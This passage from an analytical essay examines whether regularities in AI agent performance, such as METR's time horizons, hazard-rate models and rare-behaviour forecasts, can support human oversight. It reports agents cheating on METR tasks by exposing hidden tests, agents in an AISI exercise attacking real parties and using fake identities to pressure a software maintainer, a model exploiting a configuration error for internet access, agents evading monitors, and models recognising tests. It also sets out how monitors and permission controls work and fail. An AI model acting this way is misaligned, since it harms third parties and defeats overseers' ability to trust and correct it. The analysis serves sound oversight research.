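Over two years, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 13, while one of 89 days multiplies it by nearly 300. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. With the new suite, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Growth was still exponential with the new tasks, but at a different rate.

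In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The trend may therefore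 continue for work that a program can score, but be of little use for predicting success on other work.

### A constant chance of failing

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simpler equation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose that an agent that hasn't yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of a task, where we count the minutes that a person would need. Its hazard rate is then constant, like that of a radioactive atom. If it completes half of all tasks of length *T*₅₀, it must complete a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long, so

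*p* = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

To find the 80% horizon, we set *p* to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

*t* = *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 × *T*₅₀.

METR's curve has two constants for each agent, but Ord's has only one, so the 50% horizon determines the 80% horizon, which makes Ord's formula easy to test. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The table adds Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, whose figures tdo (2025) relays from METR in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread.

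| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's formula | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 231 minutes | about 70 minutes |

The formula overestimates success on short tasks for all three agents. It predicts that Claude Opus 4.5 will fail 6% of 27-minute tasks, whereas METR's curve puts the failure rate at 20%. On long tasks, the formula predicts lower success rates than METR's curve. For tasks of about 19 hours, four times Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the formula predicts a 6% success rate, while METR's curve predicts about 31%.

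We should be careful with this test because METR reads both horizons off a fitted curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve, lowering the 80% horizon and raising the 50% horizon. When METR changed its data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the agent never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours. The ratio between them rose from about 0.10 to about 0.23, closing more than half of the gap to Ord's 0.32. Much of the gap for this agent therefore depends on how it does on tasks that should be easy.

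### A hazard that falls, or tasks that differ

A slightly more general equation allows the hazard to change as a task goes on:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*κ*).

This is a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study how long machines run and patients survive. If *κ* is 1, the curve is the same as Ord's formula. If *κ* is below 1, the hazard falls over time, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a later analysis of METR's data found *κ* values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. For Claude Opus 4.5, a *κ* of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes and a *κ* of 0.9 would put it at 82 minutes. Both are closer to METR's figure than Ord's 93 minutes is.

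Ord changed his mind in response, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The hazard might plausibly fall during a task. For example, an agent that misunderstands its instructions may do so at the start, and one that has set up its files correctly has already avoided many possible mistakes.

But a curve with a falling hazard doesn't show that the hazard falls within any task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, each several hours long, and the hazard is constant within every task. Half the tasks are easy for it, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes.

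1. In the first half-hour, the agent fails 25 hard tasks and about 1 easy one, or 26% of the total.
2. In the second half-hour, it fails about 14 of the remaining 74, or 18%.
3. In the third, it fails about 7 of the remaining 60, or 12%.

The overall hazard falls because the agent tends to fail the hard tasks early, leaving mostly easy ones. If tasks of every length were divided this way, the agent's 50% horizon would be about 111 minutes and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes. The ratio is 0.19, well below 0.32, even though Ord's formula is exactly right for each task. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

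METR's results show that tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time (2 in 64).

Zhao proves that the problem is general. If an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve for it could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, from tasks whose hazards fall, or from tasks whose hazards rise. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, because they all produce exactly the same curve.

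### Running the same task twice

Repeated attempts can help to separate these explanations. If the hazard within a task is constant, the agent's chance of succeeding twice in two independent attempts is

2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀) × 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀) = 2^(−2*t*/*T*₅₀),

which is its chance of succeeding once at a similar task twice as long. This remains true after we average over easy and hard tasks, provided that the mixture is the same at every length. In the example above, two attempts at a 30-minute task would both succeed about 60% of the time, and so would single attempts at 60-minute tasks.

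If the hazard falls within tasks, an agent should be as likely to succeed at two tasks of the same length as at a single task more than twice as long. If the hazard rises, the equally difficult single task should be less than twice as long. Zhao estimated this ratio of lengths from METR's records of individual attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the ratio was about 1.35, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.1 to 1.7. The intervals for the other four leading models on that suite were also entirely below 2. None of the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence showed a falling hazard for any model.

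This is evidence against the explanation that Ord adopted in February, but it isn't conclusive. On the newer suite, when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed on people, the intervals for all ten leading models included 2. The method also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, but two attempts that hit the same fault in METR's equipment would not be. Even if the result is right, it might only mean that a task's difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time it takes a person. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths, for instance by asking for the first two, four and eight stages of one project.

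### What these equations could explain

Ord's formula assumes that a task is a chain of steps and that failing any step ruins the whole task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *s*, it completes *n* steps with probability *s*^*n*. When *s* is 99%, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If an engineer halves the rate of mistakes, so that *s* is 99.5%, the agent has an even chance of completing 138. If the formula were true, we could therefore use it to work out what to change to make an agent succeed at longer tasks, which is what Woodward thinks an explanation should let us do.

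It would also be consistent with Adams and Aizawa's view. Someone could measure how often the model makes a bad request and how often each tool fails, then use these rates to calculate how likely the agent is to succeed at a long task. The time horizon would then be a regularity of the whole system but not an additional law.

Real agents can repair their mistakes, which complicates this account. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons partly to models that adapt better when something goes wrong. The calculation can still account for this. If an agent fixes half of its bad steps before they do any harm, its rate of fatal mistakes halves and its horizon doubles, just as if it had made half as many mistakes. But we would have to measure recovery separately, and it may depend on the tool. An agent has a much better chance of recovering when a program returns a clear error message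 than when it silently returns the wrong data.

The trend over calendar time explains nothing by itself. Keeping a finished model in storage for seven months wouldn't double its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates horizons. Dates predict horizons because companies have kept adding computing power, training data and better methods, so a release date is like the barometer reading in Woodward's example. If companies stopped, the trend would fail without warning.

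A held-out test can't remove this risk. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits the trend to earlier models and compares it with later ones, but warns that this check "cannot validate the future path".

### Predicting tasks left out of the fit

METR has also tested which curves best predict results they weren't fitted to. In the March note, it removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted how well an agent would do on the missing family. METR's usual curve predicted best when it used a single value of *β* for every model. Weibull curves did about as well as METR's standard fit, so this test gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

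That result suggests that models differ mainly in how long a task they can handle, and much less in how quickly their success falls on longer tasks. If so, we could estimate *β* from older models and measure only *h* for a new one. This would give the time horizon an advantage over Szot and colleagues' scaling law, whose constants changed greatly between model sizes.

Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by dropping the assumption that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. They estimated how difficulty changes with length from 228 tasks and 26 models, and tested the result on held-out task families. Their curve scored better than the best of METR's on all 12 of their accuracy measures. It is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for these models than a 2-minute one. On METR's chart,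 a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but it requires much less improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that similar flat or steep regions could appear among tasks longer than those METR has tested. When they wrote, METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours. Nobody can tell from a good fit below 30 hours whether a 100-hour task would be slightly or vastly harder.

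### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions, and horizons differ greatly on other kinds of tasks. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

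For some kinds of work, the length of a task hardly predicts success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. This is reasonable, since a time horizon would mean little on such a benchmark, but it also means that we can't use the remaining benchmarks to show that horizons work for every kind of task.

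OpenAI's own research provides a better test because the tasks are real. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates success rates for coding agents on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 4 to 8 hours. If the longer tasks take about twice as long, a constant hazard implies that their success rate should be the square of the rate for the shorter tasks. On METR's original suite, doubling the task length typically multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8, which gives a second prediction. The table compares both predictions with OpenAI's estimates.

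| Month in 2026 | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours, constant hazard | 4–8 hours, METR's typical slope | 4–8 hours, OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 14% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 32% | 35% |

METR's slope does surprisingly well here, given that it comes from different tasks, older models and another organisation's harness. Two comparisons are far too few to establish a law, and we had to guess how task lengths were distributed within each group. Still, we would hope to see this kind of transfer if the regularity depended on more than METR's choice of tasks.

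The horizon itself doesn't transfer in the same way. A 46% success rate on tasks that take 2 to 4 hours suggests a 50% horizon under 3 hours, although METR had already measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Someone who plans to rely on an agent should therefore measure *h* on their own tasks, even if METR's curve has the right shape.

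### Few long tasks, and agents that cheat

The longest tasks have the most influence on the horizons of the best models, and METR knows the least about them. The suite released in January 2026 had 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. It calculates that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length. A task listed at 16 hours might easily take 6 hours or 40. METR points out that errors of this size probably make its longest tasks look longer than they are, and so exaggerate the horizons of the best models.

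In June 2026, METR (2026) met a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent often passed tasks by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the instructions ruled out. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimate of the 50% horizon depends on how one scores these attempts:

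| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, which would take more than a year even at one doubling every 89 days.

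A better curve wouldn't solve this problem, because researchers have to decide what counts as success before they can fit one. Cheating is a failure if they want to predict whether an agent will do the work its user asked for, but it shows an ability if they want to predict how well the agent finds ways around obstacles. Leaving out the cheating attempts isn't neutral either, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR would have learned the most about the agent.

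### Scoring a forecast made in 2025

A forecast with a date is a stricter test than any fit to old data. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published one in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six methods by using them to predict the known results of 38 language models, and then applied one that works in two steps:

1. Use a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, a score based on how often people prefer its answers to those of other models.
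2. Use that rating to predict its success rate as an agent on a benchmark.

One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software bugs that Kim and colleagues also used. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of its problems and general-purpose agents in a simple harness would solve 54%. They thought the forecast might be too cautious, because it didn't account for models that improve by using more computing power on each answer.

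The forecast for the best agents was roughly right, but about 6 points too high. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the highest scores at the turn of the year. Assuming no change since April 2025, when a commenter in tdo's forum thread put the best score at about 64%, would have given a figure 17 points too low. The forecast for simple harnesses was 20 points too low, as Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 74% of the problems in a harness that gave it little more than a command line. Pimpale and colleagues had overestimated how much a model would depend on its harness. They expected a gap of 33 points between simple and highly developed agents, and it turned out to be about 7.

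The benchmark has also turned out to be a poor choice for forecasting. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. In September, the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

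If the audit is right that 59.4% of 138 problems were faulty, then about 16% of the benchmark (82 problems) was faulty. An agent that solved every problem, but had its correct solutions to those 82 rejected, would score about 84%. To reach the forecast 87%, it would have had to pass some of the faulty tests, perhaps by luck or by remembering the published answers. A higher score would have made the forecast more accurate, but the agents might not have been any better at repairing software.

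## Whether such regularities would support oversight

A company that lets an AI agent issue refunds needs to know more about the agent than its average score. Oversight is people's ability to foresee, monitor, correct and stop what an agent does. Whoever oversees this agent would like to predict

1. whether it will succeed at a particular task;
2. how it will fail if it doesn't succeed, for instance by stopping with an error message or by paying the wrong customer;
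3. how often it will do something rare and harmful, such as deleting the customer database;
4. what will change if someone gives it another tool.

We can use a curve of average success to estimate how many tasks in a batch will succeed, but not which ones. By METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 completes about 82% of tasks that take a person an hour, so someone who gives it 200 of them should expect about 36 failures. They would still have to check all 200 results to find those 36. The curve also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from serious ones. An agent that deleted a database once in 10,000 runs would have almost the same curve as one that never did. Anyone who adds a tool also has to measure the curve again, unless they already know how such a tool affects it.

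### Predicting success task by task

Better predictions of individual successes are possible. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores 79.8% on problems from a mathematics competition. From that average alone, we would have to predict the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

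They describe tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other things that make a question harder, such as how unusual it is. A rubric defines the levels of each scale, from 0 to "5 or above". A language model used these rubrics to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it gets half of the questions right.

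In a simplified example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. We should expect the model to fail because its second ability is too low. We can also infer that it would probably succeed if we rewrote the question to lower that demand to 1. Woodward wants explanations to support this kind of reasoning, but a curve of average success doesn't support it.

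Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 language models to predict the model's success on a question from the question's demands and how easily one could guess the answer. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect predictor scores 1, and using the model's average score as the forecast for every question gives 0.5. The table compares their method with a language model they trained to predict success directly from the question's text.

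| Questions in the test | Prediction from demands | Prediction from text |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to those used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The two methods did equally well on familiar kinds of question, but the scales were more useful on unfamiliar ones.

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and fails 20, and an overseer has time to check 20 results. If they choose at random, they will find about 4 of the failures. If they check the tasks with the lowest forecasts of success, they will find about 11 with an AUROC of 0.84 and about 9 with an AUROC of 0.75, assuming the forecasts for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width. That is a large improvement, but the overseer would still miss about half of the failures.

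Predictions also got worse for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks, whereas for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that their questions include too few very hard ones and don't cover enough combinations of demands.

They tested models that answer questions, not agents that use tools. The method might extend to agents, but a tool would change the model's abilities. A calculator should raise a model's score on quantitative demands and do little for its knowledge of history. If we could work out the model's new abilities from its old ones and the tool's functions, as Adams and Aizawa's view implies, we wouldn't have to test the model again with each new tool.

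### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company might test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it, but users may then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports a regularity that helps predict rare behaviors that such a test could miss.

Because a model's answers vary, it might give a harmless answer to a query 999 times and a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every query in the test, either by sampling many answers or from the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful answer. They then look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n* their equation is

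−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

where they estimate the constants *c* and *k* from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in a thousand. This tenfold increase in *n* halves −ln *Q*, from 13.8 to 6.9. According to the equation, every further tenfold increase will halve it again, which means taking the square root of *Q*. So one query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability above about 3%, and one in 100,000 above about 18%. A test that took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing harmful, but if users sent 100,000 queries, the model would probably give at least one harmful answer.

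Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the result for 90,000. Some forecasts were much further off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumed that the risks followed a bell-shaped distribution on a suitable scale, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, against 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they might lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

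They also tried to forecast misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against what the model's developers intended. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option would give it more power, keep it from being shut down, or move its own files elsewhere. For cases where no instructions in the small test had made the model favour such an option, they forecast how often instructions in the larger set would do so. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

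A forecast with an error of this size can still be useful. Suppose a company expects an agent to do something harmful once in 100,000 runs, but the true rate could be ten times higher or lower. Over a million runs, the company should prepare for between 1 and 100 incidents. It can go ahead if each incident would cost a few pounds, but it should wait if a single incident could ruin it.

The harder problem is that Jones and colleagues assume users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, and they didn't study what happens when the queries change. An agent's other inputs can change too, because the model reads a new reply after every tool call. A new tool can put it in situations that none of the test queries produced. Estimating the probabilities also takes a lot of time and compute if it means repeating a run of several hours hundreds of times.

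### Agents that succeed once and fail the next time

An overseer can learn to work with an agent that fails in the same places every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether current agents are like this. Borrowing ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering, they propose 12 measures in four groups:

- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same results in the same way when it repeats a task;
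- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions, tool faults and changes in the format of its tools;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm this does.

Their measure of consistent outcomes shows why an average isn't enough. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, that task scores

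(2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Consider two agents that both succeed on 60% of their attempts. One always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so it scores 1. The other solves each task on three attempts out of five, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The company can keep the consistent agent away from the 40 tasks it can't do, but it has to check everything the inconsistent agent does.

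The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks involving web browsing and files (the GAIA benchmark) and 26 airline customer service tasks (τ-bench). Five attempts are rather few for the consistency measure, since an agent that succeeded or failed at random would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0.

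Over the two years, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, which rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had already solved. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their attempts vary more.

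Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But a perfectly calibrated agent can still give no useful warning. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, an overseer can't tell which tasks it will fail. To decide what to check, the overseer needs the agent to be less confident when it fails. Newer models generally did better at this on the airline tasks, but on GAIA they hadn't noticeably improved, and some of the most recent had got worse.

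Most agents did nearly as well when the researchers made some tool calls fail, renamed parameters or changed the format of replies. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble, especially for some models. The tool results are an encouraging sign that regularities might survive a change of tools, but the changes tested were mild. Renaming a refund function is a much smaller change than giving an agent that could only answer questions the power to issue refunds.

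Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark, so another harness could give different results. They used a language model to judge whether agents had broken rules. The most capable models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare, though the agents often charged or refunded the wrong amount. They left safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

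They also think the reliability an agent needs depends on how much it does without a person. If a programmer reads every suggestion before using it, an agent that is right 90% of the time can be very helpful. If the same agent issues refunds with nobody checking, its mistakes in the other 10% of cases reach customers.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found some of the behaviour that overseers worry about. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on a simulated network, using seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI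 found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5 to 14% if the runs were independent and each carried the same risk. Neither assumption is true here. One agent left public messages with accounts and files for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A single agent's behaviour could therefore affect several runs, which makes the true uncertainty larger than this interval.

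The risk also differed greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8% is an average over this mixture of models and doesn't describe any of them well. If AISI had run only Mythos 5, the average would have been more than twice as high.

We can't apply even the 21% to Mythos 5 in other settings. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude it could not solve the challenge within its intended scope. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone. Each of these conditions could have raised the rate, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

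In Woodward's terms, the 21% is like the accelerator rule that holds only on a flat, dry road. To predict what Mythos 5 would do with other tools, we would need to know how the rate depends on internet access, filters, the difficulty of the task and the wording of the instructions. AISI could learn this by changing one condition at a time over many runs, and might also find that the conditions interact. For example, an impossible task might lead to harm only when the model has internet access, which might itself be fairly harmless with an easy task.

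### What a clean record shows

The five other models did nothing unauthorised in 44 runs. This is reassuring, but 44 runs are too few to show that such actions are rare. If every run independently carries a risk *p*, the chance of seeing no harmful action in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To find an upper limit for *p*, we ask which value would give a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

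*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 44 runs, it gives an upper limit of about 7%. But the runs were spread over five models, so we know much less about each one. If each model had nine runs, the exact equation gives a limit of about 28%, which is higher than the rate for Mythos 5. A model as likely to misbehave as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

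To show that an action happens less than once in 1,000 runs, we need about 3,000 runs in which it never happens, and to show that it happens less than once in 100,000 runs, about 300,000. Few testers can do that many runs of a long task. Jones and colleagues' method can use fewer queries because it takes into account how close the model came to the harmful action on each query, not just whether the action occurred. But we have to trust that their equation holds beyond the range that anyone has tested.

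### Agents that recognise a test

These calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use. But an agent might avoid harmful actions when there are signs of a test, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient password. Similarly, police would underestimate speeding if they measured it only from marked cars, because drivers slow down when they see one.

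Researchers have generally found that leading models can tell many tests from ordinary use, though by no means all, and the results vary with the model and the kind of test. Suppose that an agent takes a harmful action in a fraction *r* of ordinary runs, recognises a fraction *d* of tests, and always behaves well when it does. Its rate in tests will then be *r*(1 − *d*), and the rule of three becomes

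*r* ≈ 3 / [*n*(1 − *d*)].

After 3,000 clean runs, we would normally put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1%. If the agent recognised 90% of the tests, the limit would be 1%. If it recognised all of them, the clean runs would be no evidence about ordinary use.

The mistake can also go the other way, because an agent that thinks it is in a simulation may do things that it would not do to real people. Anthropic describes tests in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In the July tests, AISI couldn't establish how far the agents believed that they were in a fictional scenario. If they did, the 21% might overstate how often Mythos 5 would knowingly target real people, though the maintainer of the software project would have had the same problem whatever the agents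 believed.

An equation that perfectly predicts an agent's behaviour in held-out tests could still be wrong about ordinary use, because the held-out cases are tests too. One response is to make the tests more realistic. AISI, for example, has simulated the work that models do inside AI companies to find out whether they would sabotage safety research. Another is to compare test results with records of ordinary use. If the agent behaves differently in the two, and differences in the tasks don't explain why, we should trust the tests less. This comparison works best for common behaviour. If an action happens once in a million runs, the records will contain few examples until many people have used the agent, and by then the action may have caused harm.

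### Limits, records and stopping

Overseers can do without some of these predictions by limiting what an agent can do. If a company lets an agent read customer records but not change them, it doesn't need to know how often the agent would try to delete them. As long as the permission system works, the agent can't delete them, regardless of its model, its instructions or whether it recognises a test. The laws of the tool are enough here, as Adams and Aizawa would expect. The company can also decide whether to add a tool by considering its worst possible use instead of estimating how the agent will probably use it.

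Permissions alone can't prevent every harm, because an agent that issues refunds must be allowed to change some things. A company can limit each refund to £50, keep a record of every tool call, and stop the agent when something looks wrong. If the agent can issue at most 100 refunds before somebody reviews the records, the company can lose at most £5,000 in refunds before the review. This limit holds however the agent behaves, but it covers only refunds. If the agent can also send emails, it might reveal private information, so the company needs a separate limit for that.

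Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI tightened such controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The company isolated untrusted code, restricted network access and reduced its systems' permanent privileges. Automated monitors examine the model's internal activity as it writes each token and pass anything suspicious to other automated systems, which review the tool calls and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is for a likely serious violation and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

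An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds can make 720 in an hour. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its alert on 28 July, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier, which limited the value of the fast response. The alert came from general security monitoring that detected unusual traffic, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch this test as it ran.

Even this kind of oversight depends on several regularities.

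Permissions have to work as their designers intended. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, strengthened its defences and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed, and training resumed on 1 October. We can predict what a tool allows from its code only if we understand the code as well as the agent does.

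Monitors have to keep catching a similar share of harmful actions when the agent or its tools change. OpenAI tested one monitor, which can pause an agent and alert its user, by replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI already knew about these situations, so new ones would be a stricter test. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR says it aims to establish more general regularities, in the form of scaling laws for how well automated monitors work.

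Agents might also learn to avoid the monitor. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have exploited one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

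People have to respond sensibly to alerts, which is difficult when most are false. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor raises an alert in 95% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 sessions, it will detect 9 or 10 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the alerts will be real, and the staff may start dismissing them. To choose a sensible alert threshold, the company needs at least a rough forecast of how often harmful sessions occur.

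Finally, the safeguards must not all fail at once. If a monitor and a permission system each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same 10%, the second safeguard adds nothing. An agent that can find flaws in software might disable both, so we can't simply multiply their separately measured miss rates.

Limiting what an agent can do, recording its actions and stopping it when necessary require fewer predictions about the agent but more knowledge of the safeguards. This is usually a good trade-off, because engineers can inspect and change a permission system much more easily than a model. It is a worse one when the agent can do serious harm with the permissions it needs for its job.

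### What European law and OpenAI ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or education, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, and stop it. They must also remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

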